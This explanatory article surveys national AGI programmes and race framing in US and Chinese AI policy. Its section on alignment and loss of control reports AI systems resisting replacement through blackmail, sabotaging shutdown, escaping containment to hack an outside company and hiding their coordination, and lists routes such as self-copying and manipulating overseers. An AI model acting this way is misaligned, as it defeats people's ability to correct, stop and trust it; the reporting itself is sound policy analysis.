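# National programmes to build artificial general intelligence, and how the idea of an AI race shapes policy

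## What a national AGI programme is and what is meant by a race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. In a national AGI programme, a state pays for and directs the building of such a system. In recent years some politicians, officials and researchers, many of them American, have called for such programmes, usually arguing that a rival state (for Americans, China) will otherwise build AGI first. Others answer that hurrying towards AGI is itself the danger, or that AGI is too distant or too ordinary to be worth racing for. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, since people on all sides use "AGI", "superintelligence" and "race" in more than one sense.

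### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ mainly over which humans the machine has to match. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires it to match the most competent humans. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires it to match only a well-educated adult, and leaves out physical skills. The gap between these standards is large, since a system could reason, read and remember as well as a typical graduate and still be much worse at chemistry than a leading chemist.

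Hendrycks and colleagues also tried to make AGI measurable. They divided intelligence into ten domains, including mathematics, working memory and vision, using a standard model of human cognition based on a century of statistical work on ability tests. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% is AGI. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both models are old now, but GPT-5's results still show how uneven a system's abilities can be. It earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. A system could therefore be excellent at the work a defence ministry cares about and remain well short of AGI on this scale. A system could also score 100% without being good at that work, because the scale measures the abilities of one educated person, not the specialised know-how needed to run an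 economy or an army.

Some researchers think it is a mistake to define AGI by comparison with humans. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not really general, so matching it would not make a machine general either. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, since people differ in schooling, culture and available tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to count. These are fair criticisms of AGI as a scientific concept, but they matter little in conversation, since many useful words are imprecise.

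Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers reserve the word for a system that would surpass the combined intelligence of humanity, as Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) note in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Many of those who expect AGI soon expect superintelligence shortly afterwards. They reason that AI research is itself a cognitive task, so a system good at it would help to build a better system, which would be better still at the research. It is still disputed whether that loop would run quickly or stall for lack of chips, electricity or new ideas.

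### When a law names AGI

The unclear meaning of AGI starts to matter once a legislature writes the term into a statute. In December 2025 the US Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to plan for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), uses the term four times. It defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI. To explain the provision, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) had to borrow a demanding definition from IBM, under which AGI is AI that equals humans at any task.

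The omission is tolerable for a planning committee but not for a ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' own summary of the bill, instead uses "match or exceed", and refers to "a broad range" of tasks where most definitions have "nearly all". The word "match" extends the ban to AGI. Because AI models have uneven abilities, the bill might even cover systems that fall short of AGI, depending on how a court read "broad range".

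If a legislature funds "AGI" without defining the term, the agency that spends the money also decides what counts as success. It could declare success after building only a modest system, or never declare success at all.

The US government has since added to the confusion over terms. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in US law, which covers much simpler software than anything researchers call superintelligent. For now, an American "Super Intelligence" project may therefore be building almost any kind of AI. Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a new legal definition within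 60 days. Only Congress could enact it, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What’s In A Name?* (2026), and it could change which products the existing AI laws cover.

### Who builds frontier AI, and what a state could add

Frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable models, are mainly private companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, even argues that the race to AGI is in practice between companies, most of them headquartered in the United States. Several have made their aim public. The start-up Safe Superintelligence is named after its goal, Meta set up a laboratory to pursue superintelligence, and the head of Alibaba has called AGI his company's primary objective. A government that wanted AGI would have to work through such companies, take them over or compete with them for staff.

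Most obviously, a state could provide money. The leading companies are not short of it, but a state does not need a return on its investment and can keep paying for work that no investor would back. Training also requires very large numbers of specialised chips and the electricity to run them. A government can help in ways that a company cannot, such as opening public land to data centres, speeding up permits for power stations and transmission lines, or giving one project priority access to scarce supplies.

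Secrecy is harder for a company to provide. A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the list has the model. Intelligence agencies have more experience than software firms at keeping foreign spies out, and a state can classify research and vet the researchers. The United States has taken only small steps in this direction so far. According to Lawfare, the defence act that created the Pentagon committee also directed the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by other states.

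Finally, a state can compel developers to cooperate. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill under which the Department of Energy would test the most powerful models and developers who refused would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). According to LegisTrack, another tracker, developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and the programme would gather evidence for Congress on wider oversight, up to national-level intervention if AI moved towards superintelligence. The Senate sent the bill to committee and it has not become law. Still, it shows that inspecting a company's model might be only a short step from controlling it.

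### Three tests for a national programme

A national AGI programme is one that the state funds and directs, with the stated aim of building AGI or superintelligence. Most of what governments do about AI fails at least one of these three conditions.

A subsidy for chip factories is public money, but the companies still decide what to build. Hawley's bill would give officials power over developers without giving them a project of their own. The Pentagon committee's remit includes AGI, but its members only forecast and report. Amadori and colleagues mention a Chinese investment of 1 trillion yuan, announced by the Bank of China, but that money is for AI and robotics in general. The "Manhattan Project-like" programme that a US congressional commission recommended in 2024 comes much closer to a national AGI programme, because the commission said the programme's purpose was to acquire AGI.

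The condition about the stated aim is the weakest of the three. A government could pursue AGI in secret, and the test would then miss what might be the most important programme. A government could also announce an AGI programme for prestige and spend the money on something else, such as chatbots for tax offices. But outsiders can check a stated aim and can seldom check a real one, so it makes sense to apply the test and then ask whether the spending matches the stated aim.

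### Competition, races and race framing

Four different things go by the name of an AI race. They call for different policies, so it is worth keeping them apart.

Economic competition is everyday rivalry between sellers. Suppose an American company and a Chinese one both offer an AI model to a bank in Brazil. Only one gets the contract, but both may grow. There is no finishing line, and the loser can try again next year with a cheaper product.

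In a technology race, two or more parties try to reach a particular capability before the others because they expect a special reward for being first. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the contest between American companies to build AGI as a race of this kind. A company or country may also believe it is in a race when no one else is trying to get there first.

An arms race is a contest in which states build up their military forces in response to one another. The standard example is the American and Soviet build-up of nuclear missiles during the Cold War. States often race more out of fear than ambition. One state arms to make itself safer, its neighbour feels less safe and arms in turn, and both end up worse off, a pattern that international relations scholars call the security dilemma. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI could cause a severe security dilemma, because some people believe that the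 first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could look at the same systems and reach opposite conclusions about who was ahead, and each might then enter a war expecting to win.

Race framing means presenting AI development as a contest between states that one will win and the others will lose. Trump did this in September 2026 when he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot", as Roll Call reported. He had said the same week that he would use "superintelligence" as his word for AI because "artificial" made it sound fake, so it is not clear whether he meant a machine more intelligent than humanity or AI in general.

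Race framing is accurate if two states really are competing for a capability that would let its owner dictate to the other. But calling the situation a race is not evidence that it is one. One still has to find out whether the rival is competing, what would count as winning, and how bad coming second would be.

### Alignment, loss of control and speed

The objection that sets AGI apart from earlier technologies is that its developers may not be able to control it. Engineers train a modern AI model by adjusting its weights until its output scores well on some measure, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. They cannot reliably tell from the weights what the model has learned to pursue. A model trained to make software pass its tests may learn to write good software or to tamper with the tests. The alignment problem is how to make an AI system act in line with its operators'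 goals.

Failing to solve this problem could lead to loss of control, where humans could no longer correct or stop a system that was pursuing goals they did not intend. Amadori and colleagues list several ways this might happen. A system might copy itself onto hardware that its developers do not control, or manipulate the people who could shut it down. Control could also be lost more slowly, without the system escaping, if organisations hand over one decision after another because the AI is cheaper and faster, until nobody is in a position to take the decisions back.

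The evidence that current systems behave in such ways comes partly from staged tests. Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to invented emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and the model often tried blackmail. In another experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down. Researchers designed these tests to see whether the behaviour was possible, so the results are weak evidence of how common it would be in ordinary use, and Amadori and colleagues judged in 2025 that the systems were too weak to succeed. A July 2026 incident at OpenAI, a leading developer, is harder to set aside. During a safety exercise, agents from a group of more than a thousand that the company was running escaped containment, hacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, and tried to conceal their coordination, according to Axios'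 *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The loss of control was not permanent.

Speed could matter because testing and correcting a model takes time. A developer who fears that a rival will release first has a reason to cut testing short. Fear that an enemy will hesitate less also gives generals a reason to let AI make military decisions. If AI systems come to do most of the research on their successors, people will have less time to notice a fault before it passes to the next model. But delay helps only if somebody uses it to work on alignment, and a careful developer who slows down alone may let a careless one get ahead.

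### The main positions

Amadori and three colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. These are a reasonable guide to the debate, as long as one remembers that they work at ControlAI, a campaign group, and Conjecture, an AI company, and argue for urgent international limits on AI.

People who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect superintelligence within years. They think whoever builds it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower or dictate to every rival. They also assume that the builders can keep the system under control. If all of this is right, the natural policy is to try to win the race, and a national programme is one way to do that.

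The extinction doctrine shares most of these expectations about speed and power but not the one about control. It holds that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it, and that the outcome could be human extinction or permanent subjection. Who wins the race therefore hardly matters, and the natural policy is to avoid it. Rendall and colleagues reach the same policy with less certainty about catastrophe by adding up three dangers: a country that starts a race may lose it, the race may lead to war, and the winner may lose control of what it has built.

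Amadori and colleagues' third group, labelled the replacement doctrine, expects AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the world order. Some of its members doubt that AGI is near. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, has said that current kinds of language model will not lead to AGI, and Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, has said that AGI is many decades away. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, though they note that forecasts have shortened quickly since. Others doubt that AGI would be decisive even if it came soon. The political scientist James Fearon, for example, argues that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. People who hold either view may still want generous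 public spending on AI, for the same reasons that governments support other important industries.

The doctrines are predictions, and they do not by themselves determine which policies a person supports. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, including one caused by deliberate misuse, at 10 to 25%. He has also written that companies in democracies must have better models than those in China. These positions are consistent if he thinks that someone will build the technology whatever his own side does. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what governments, especially China's, are trying to build.

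## Which government programmes aim at AGI

No government is openly running a large programme that passes all three tests of funding, direction and stated aim. The clearest example is only a proposal, made in the United States in 2024, which Congress has not taken up. The closest existing match is a research institute in Beijing. Several bigger and better-known projects pass one or two of the tests, but people often describe them as if they passed all three.

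| Programme or body | Does the state pay? | Does the state direct the work? | Is AGI the stated aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to the US Congress, 2024 | It would | Partly, through contracts | Yes |
| Genesis Mission (US, AI for science) | Yes, with partners | Yes | No |
| Stargate (US, data centres for OpenAI) | Mostly no | No | Yes, for OpenAI |
| Super Intelligence Office (US military) | Yes | Yes | No |
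| South Korea's model competition | Partly | Partly, by setting targets | No |
| "AI Plus" (China, wider use of AI) | Partly | Partly | No |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | Largely | Partly | Yes |

### The proposal to Congress

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a 12-member body that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on trade and security relations with China. It cannot fund programmes or make law. In November 2024 its members unanimously approved a report with 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

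The definition of AGI in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) has two parts that do not match. In the first, AGI means systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which is a demanding version of the usual definition. In the second, AGI "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most researchers call superintelligence. A programme that had to meet the second part would have to continue well past the point where many people would say AGI had arrived. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working-group paper on Chinese industry, still cites the 2024 definition in a list of key terms.

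One of the two specific measures the commissioners asked Congress for was broad authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, along with funding for them. Congress normally decides spending a year at a time. Longer contracts remove some of the risk for companies, which are unlikely to build a data centre for a customer that may have no budget the next year.

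The other measure was a "DX" rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The US government can attach a priority rating to an order, which the supplier must then fill ahead of its ordinary business. DX is the top rating, reserved for programmes of "the highest national priority", as The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* explains. If the AGI project and a bank both wanted the same batch of chips, the project would get them first. It would also come ahead of lower-rated military orders, so the measure could delay weapons. The Commission did not say how far the "ecosystem" extends, and it could plausibly include electrical transformers and cooling equipment.

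Neither measure would have the state build anything itself. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the idea to his colleagues, told Axios in early 2025 that the project "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", and that the Commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme had also worked through contracts with industry. The proposal is therefore less dramatic than its wording suggests. A government that buys AGI under contract has some control because it can set milestones and withhold payment, but the company's researchers would still make most of the technical decisions. The proposal passes the test of direction only loosely, and the degree of government control would depend on contracts that have not yet been written.

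The commissioners also differed in what they claimed about China. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser to the head of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", in a report carried by ThePrint. Kuiken told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. This precautionary argument would support the same programme whether or not China was racing, and its weakness is that no evidence about China could count against it.

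Axios also asked about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one. His answer assumes that whoever builds AGI could control it. Helberg made a more modest suggestion, that faster permits for data centres could be one example of a public-private partnership. Congress could speed up permits without an AGI programme.

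### What became of the proposal

Congress has not created the programme. Lawmakers were mostly busy with a budget bill when Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, spoke to Axios. Congress did eventually order the Pentagon to form its planning committee, but that committee has no mandate to build AGI.

In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview with two of the commissioners, Kuiken gave a general explanation for why Congress may be slow to act on this kind of advice. He compared legislators to people in a boat who deal with the nearest alligators first, and described the Commission's job as drawing attention to problems that are not yet in the headlines. On this view, a recommendation can be useful even if nobody adopts it, because it makes an idea familiar. This recommendation may well have done so, though the effect is hard to measure.

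The Commission itself then turned to other priorities, at least in public. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) has 28 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners ranked as most important. The first is for a single agency to enforce sanctions and export controls. Others cover biotechnology, medicines, the power grid and the sale of AI chips, where the Commission wanted to let Chinese customers rent advanced chips through the cloud instead of buying them. None of the ranked recommendations that the Commission made public is for an AGI programme. The Commission now used the language of racing for quantum computing. It presumed that China was "actively racing" to build quantum computers able to break codes, and was probably hiding its best work.

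However, one of the ten, from the chapter on innovation, is classified. The public report says only that it concerns "U.S.-China advanced technology competition". It may have nothing to do with AGI, but it would be a natural place for a revised version of the 2024 proposal. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the Commission dropped the proposal or classified it.

The record for the following year is also incomplete. The contents page of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, lists no chapter on AGI. The only chapter with AI in its title is about China's attempt to control every layer of the technology, "from Wafer to Weights". Press coverage focused on other subjects. Gertz, in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*, wrote about cyber operations, military purges and preparations against Taiwan. UA.News' *US Commission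 Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, covered the Commission's finding that China still has much less computing power than the United States, mainly because of American export controls. This doesn't show that the Commission has dropped the proposal, since a recommendation can appear in a chapter on another subject. Two of the proposal's supporters, Schriver and Kuiken, were also the Commission's chair and vice chair by November 2026.

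### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the programme that officials and journalists most often compare to the Manhattan Project. President Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025. According to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission*, the order required the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, to combine the data, supercomputers and expertise of all the national laboratories into one system. These laboratories began with nuclear weapons research and now do much of the government's work in physics, energy and materials.

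The Energy Department wants to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years. It imagines AI taking part in the whole research process, from reading papers and proposing hypotheses to designing experiments, operating instruments and analysing the results. On 22 July 2026 the department announced the first 278 projects, chosen from more than 5,000 applications. According to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese commentary that draws on the department's documents, universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4. The subjects range from nuclear fusion to the history of the universe.

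Prometheus, led by Idaho National Laboratory, is the largest project singled out in the commentary. It aims to produce a nuclear reactor that AI helps to design, build and run, while at least doubling the speed of the work and cutting operating costs by more than half. It is the only one of the 278 projects with second-stage funding, $60 million over three years, and industry has promised more than $200 million on top. The other teams have about nine months to earn a place in the second stage. The director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects roughly one in ten to succeed, and some scientists worry that the short deadline will favour quick demonstrations over basic research.

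The size of the budget is less clear. The White House has announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments, and the Energy Department more than $800 million from partners. In the summary of Huxiu's article, the $5 billion is for the 278 projects, but in the body it is for the Mission as a whole. The second reading is more plausible, because $5 billion split among 278 projects would give each about $18 million for nine months of work, nearly as much as the flagship, Prometheus, gets in a year. Microsoft has also offered $40 million in computing credits, and IBM $50 million in access to its quantum computers.

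Japan is the Mission's first foreign partner. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site relaying a UPI report, put the total budget at $1 billion and Japan's contribution at half of that. The total conflicts with the White House's figure, unless it covers only the part of the programme that the two countries share, so Japan's reported $500 million may not be half of the Mission's whole budget. Japan also brings expertise in quantum technology, fusion and biotechnology, and in return gets access to American data and technology.

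The Genesis Mission clearly passes the first two tests. The state pays for it, and officials choose the problems and teams and decide which teams continue. It fails the test of stated aim, because the order and the department's plans are meant to produce faster science and national strength, not AGI.

The programme is still hard to classify, because a machine that could carry out research in any field, from the first reading to the final analysis, would do much of what most definitions of AGI demand. The national laboratories could also use a good automated scientist to improve AI, so a programme that had never mentioned AGI might end up contributing to it.

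But each project can succeed without a general system. A tool can excel at reactor design without covering neutrino physics, and the teams do not have to combine their tools into one system. Most teams are using AI to answer scientific questions, not trying to train a model that rivals those of the frontier developers. If the Energy Department began training one very large general-purpose model for all its laboratories, the case for calling the Mission an AGI programme would be much stronger, whatever its stated aim.

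### Stargate

Unlike the Genesis Mission, Stargate is a private project. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle announced it with Trump at the White House in January 2025. They planned to spend up to $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI, a hundred times the $5 billion that the White House later promised for Genesis. OpenAI has said since its founding that it wants to build AGI, and it mentioned AGI when it announced the project.

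The project aims at AGI, but the US government neither funds nor runs it. Trump offered political support and help getting electricity supplies built quickly. OpenAI decides what to train on the machines. The project has some foreign public money, because one of its first investors was MGX, a fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi.

The setting of the announcement made Stargate look like a national project, and foreign governments could reasonably wonder how private it is. The government could also bring it very close to what Kuiken described by giving OpenAI a long contract to deliver AGI and a DX rating for its chips. Without such a contract, Stargate is a company's AGI project with the government's approval.

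### "Super Intelligence": new names and new programmes

In the autumn of 2026 the US government gained a Super Intelligence Force, a Super Intelligence Office and a Super Intelligence Task Force. So far the government has mostly changed names, and has not begun the crash programme to build superintelligence that those names might suggest.

Trump's order of 29 September on the new term covered official communications, websites and documents that do not have the force of statute. ExecutiveGov reports that it did not require agencies to change existing regulations, contracts or grants. Some agencies acted quickly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes its AI work on a page that dates from 2017, is now called *Super intelligence*, and was last modified one day after the order. That work consists of research, testing, guidelines and standards. One of the first links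 on the page still leads to the "AI Risk Management Framework", so both names appear there.

The military's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office similarly became the Super Intelligence Office, with a new logo, web address and social media accounts. The department said that existing programmes, requests for bids and partnerships with companies would continue as before. The office supports the Maven Smart System and a shared data platform, on which Accenture has an $821 million task order. The department also runs GenAI.mil, a hub of generative AI tools that has had 1.7 million users. These programmes apply existing AI to military work, and none is an attempt to build a machine more capable than humans at everything.

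The head of the office, Cameron Stanley, described its mission more grandly, saying it would harness "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain". If he was using the ordinary meaning of superintelligence, this was a clear statement that a state was seeking a decisive strategic advantage. If he was using the meaning in Trump's order, he meant only that the military wants to use AI well. Foreign intelligence officers would find it hard to tell which he meant.

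Trump announced a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026 after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its task is to coordinate federal work on AI. ExecutiveGov lists among its members the Pentagon's head of research, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the director of the office that manages federal employees. It looks like a group for settling disputes between agencies. There is no sign yet that it has laboratories or a budget for training models, but with direct access to the president, it could become the body that decides to seek them.

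A month later the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said in the announcement that "SI development will continue to be powered by American innovators", a clear sign that the administration expects companies, not the state, to build it.

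A more substantial change in military AI came in June 2026, before the new vocabulary, when Trump signed a memorandum replacing the Biden administration's main directive on AI and national security. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the memorandum directed agencies to ensure that nobody, including its developer, could disable or modify an AI system that American forces depend on without prior approval. It also called for a new directive on autonomous weapons and offered companies help in protecting advanced AI. A developer that sells a model to the military therefore gives up some control over it. This increases state power over private AI and is relevant to any future national programme, but the memorandum was about using and guarding AI rather than racing to AGI.

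### Europe, Japan and South Korea

Other rich democracies spend public money on AI mainly because they do not want to depend entirely on American or Chinese companies. They usually call this goal "sovereignty".

The European Union plans to help pay for several "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres where European companies and researchers could train advanced models. Britain has set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support domestic companies. It also funds the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities but does not build its own. Japan subsidises computing power for its own model developers and also contributes to the Genesis Mission.

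South Korea has the most directed of these programmes. In 2025 its government picked five teams to build national models, gave them computing power and data, and planned to eliminate the weaker teams in stages. The target was a model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. This suggests that South Korea wants a reliable model of its own and is willing to follow the leaders, rather than trying to reach AGI first.

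These programmes could all contribute to AGI. A gigafactory can be used to train any kind of model, and a government could adopt a more ambitious goal once the machines were running. For now, the programmes are industrial policy, justified partly on security grounds.

### China's plans and institutes

In 2017, China's State Council published a national AI strategy to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan covers research, industry, education and defence. A country could lead in AI without achieving AGI, but the plan's scale has led some American officials to see it as an AGI programme under another name.

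Chinese policy statements about AGI are hard to interpret because the phrase usually translated as AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, such as the language models behind ordinary chatbots. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to its risks. The leaders may have meant a machine that equals humans, or products like ChatGPT. The Beijing city government used the same phrase in the title of a 2023 policy that dealt largely with computing power, data and large language models, which favours the second reading.

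More recent Chinese policy emphasises using AI. In August 2025 the State Council launched "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. Its headline targets are for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". The USCC's *Two Loops* paper similarly describes a strategy in which factories use cheap, openly available models, collect data from that use and improve as a result. The paper is useful evidence because the Commission, which had proposed the American AGI programme, does not usually play down Chinese ambitions.

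The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is the strongest candidate for a Chinese AGI programme, though it is much smaller than any of these plans. It opened in 2020 to build AGI, and officials in the city and national governments helped create and pay for it. Its founder, Zhu Songchun, had returned from a professorship in California. He leads the research himself, so the state directs the work less closely than it would in a military laboratory. Still, the institute comes closer to passing all three tests than anything the United States has.

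Zhu, however, has long argued that systems need to learn from small amounts of data, understand cause and effect, and have values of their own. He is not trying to win by training the largest language model. The institute's best-known creation is Tong Tong, a virtual child that explores a simulated home and sets itself tasks. This approach may or may not lead to AGI, but it does not require the enormous data centres that worry American officials.

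In 2023 Zhu urged the government to give AGI the same priority it once gave to "two bombs, one satellite", the Cold War programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and its first satellite. A year later the USCC made a very similar request to Congress, also using a nuclear weapons programme as its model. China's leaders have not announced such a programme either. The Chinese developers with the strongest general models, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are companies, and both have named AGI as their aim. Their position is much like OpenAI's, except that the Chinese state has more ways to direct companies.

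## Whether the United States and China are racing to AGI

The United States and China are racing to AGI only if three conditions hold. Both governments must be funding or directing the work, because competition between companies from different countries is not a race between states. Both must want to reach AGI first. And each must respond to the other, for example by spending more when its rival seems to be getting closer. Without that response, the two countries might be building similar things at the same time, each for its own reasons.

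Whether the two countries are racing depends on what their governments intend, which outsiders have to infer from documents, spending and behaviour. Many of these outsiders also want something, such as a bigger budget or an international treaty.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, thinks the United States and China are not racing to AGI. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 book, he points out that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He concludes that the story of a US-China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in Amadori et al.). He writes that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West and do not match how people in China talk about AI or develop it. He also calls the story "almost entirely constructed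 and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.).

His claim is narrower than the title suggests. He accepts that AI may at some point allow the leading country to keep its advantage indefinitely, but he denies that China is already competing for such a lasting advantage.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing the race to 2017, when China published its national AI strategy. That year, according to a New Yorker report cited in the article, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials that China had already begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. No such Chinese project has come to light since. Zhu Songchun asked the Chinese government for a similar project in 2023, so it presumably did not already have one.

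However, a company that wants subsidies, and so has a reason to exaggerate a threat, would describe a real threat in much the same words. Its motives therefore do not settle whether the threat is real, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument depends more on the evidence from China than on the motives of Americans.

The critics of the race story are also less independent of one another than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh made the same case in an essay, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, and co-wrote the research on which Transformer based its article. Rendall and colleagues rely on both his chapter and that research. Ó hÉigeartaigh has held this general position for years. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2017) were already looking for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation. Transformer discloses that its main funder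 is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation has also funded the other side of the argument, through two think tanks that, according to the article, helped to shape the Biden administration's strategy against China.

### The evidence behind the USCC proposal

The commissioners who proposed an American AGI programme in 2024 study China, so they should have been well placed to show that China had one. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whose article Rendall and colleagues cite, went through the Commission's 793-page report on the day it came out. He found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages that recommended building it. He found no evidence for Commissioner Jacob Helberg's statement to Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, and Helberg did not reply to his request for comment.

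Lovely then looked at the Chinese government's public 2017 strategy, which set a target of a 1 trillion yuan AI industry in 2030. He judged this to be only a little above market forecasts and concluded that the strategy was an ordinary plan for industrial growth. He also found basic errors in the Commission's report, including several references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. The errors suggest that nobody with technical knowledge had checked the text, but they are not evidence about China.

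The weak point in Lovely's own argument is that the Chinese plan predates ChatGPT. Chinese leaders may have changed their minds about AGI after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, as many people did. If they had decided to race, they had probably done so recently, and they had no obvious reason to announce it. Lovely answered that the Commission's failure to find evidence of a Chinese race was fairly convincing evidence that there wasn't one. This is a good answer for public evidence, because the commissioners wanted to persuade Congress and would surely have printed anything useful. It is weaker if they had seen classified material that they could not print. Lovely also had a stake in the argument, as he was writing a book about the race to superintelligence and strongly opposed it.

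China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, the subject of the Commission's 2026 chapter, is good evidence that China wants to be self-reliant but only weak evidence about whether it is racing to AGI. A country whose rival could cut off its supply of chips would need its own just as much to keep AI running in its banks and factories as to win a race to AGI.

### Are both states taking part?

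China's government supports its AI developers. Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated the spread of Chinese models in American business, and the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the results on 20 November. In the foreword to the full report, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, the two Republican chairmen write that leading Chinese developers can sustain heavy losses because they have help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. Annex B covers this support.

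The committees want the United States to build cheap alternatives to Chinese models, so they had a reason to stress Beijing's role. But other sources also report heavy state funding. According to Mint's *The brains who powered China’s surprising AI leap*, nearly half of all equity investment in China in the first half of 2026 went into AI, and most of it came from government-backed funds. Leia Wang estimates in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that the state committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures over eighteen months.

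The way the state spends this money matters more than the amount. Wang, a researcher on technology policy, compares the spending with China's earlier support for solar panels and electric vehicles, where state capital built up whole industries. China's AI market is so crowded that roughly 80,000 companies have closed in the past two years. A government racing to AGI would more likely choose two or three laboratories and give them every advanced chip it could find. Transformer reports that China has made no concerted move to centralise its computing power in this way.

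This could change. *Full Stack* (2025), a study by RAND, an American think tank that advises the US government, describes a national network that China is building to pool computing power across public and private data centres. The network could one day serve a single large project. But RAND finds that the state has so far allocated AI chips to companies inefficiently.

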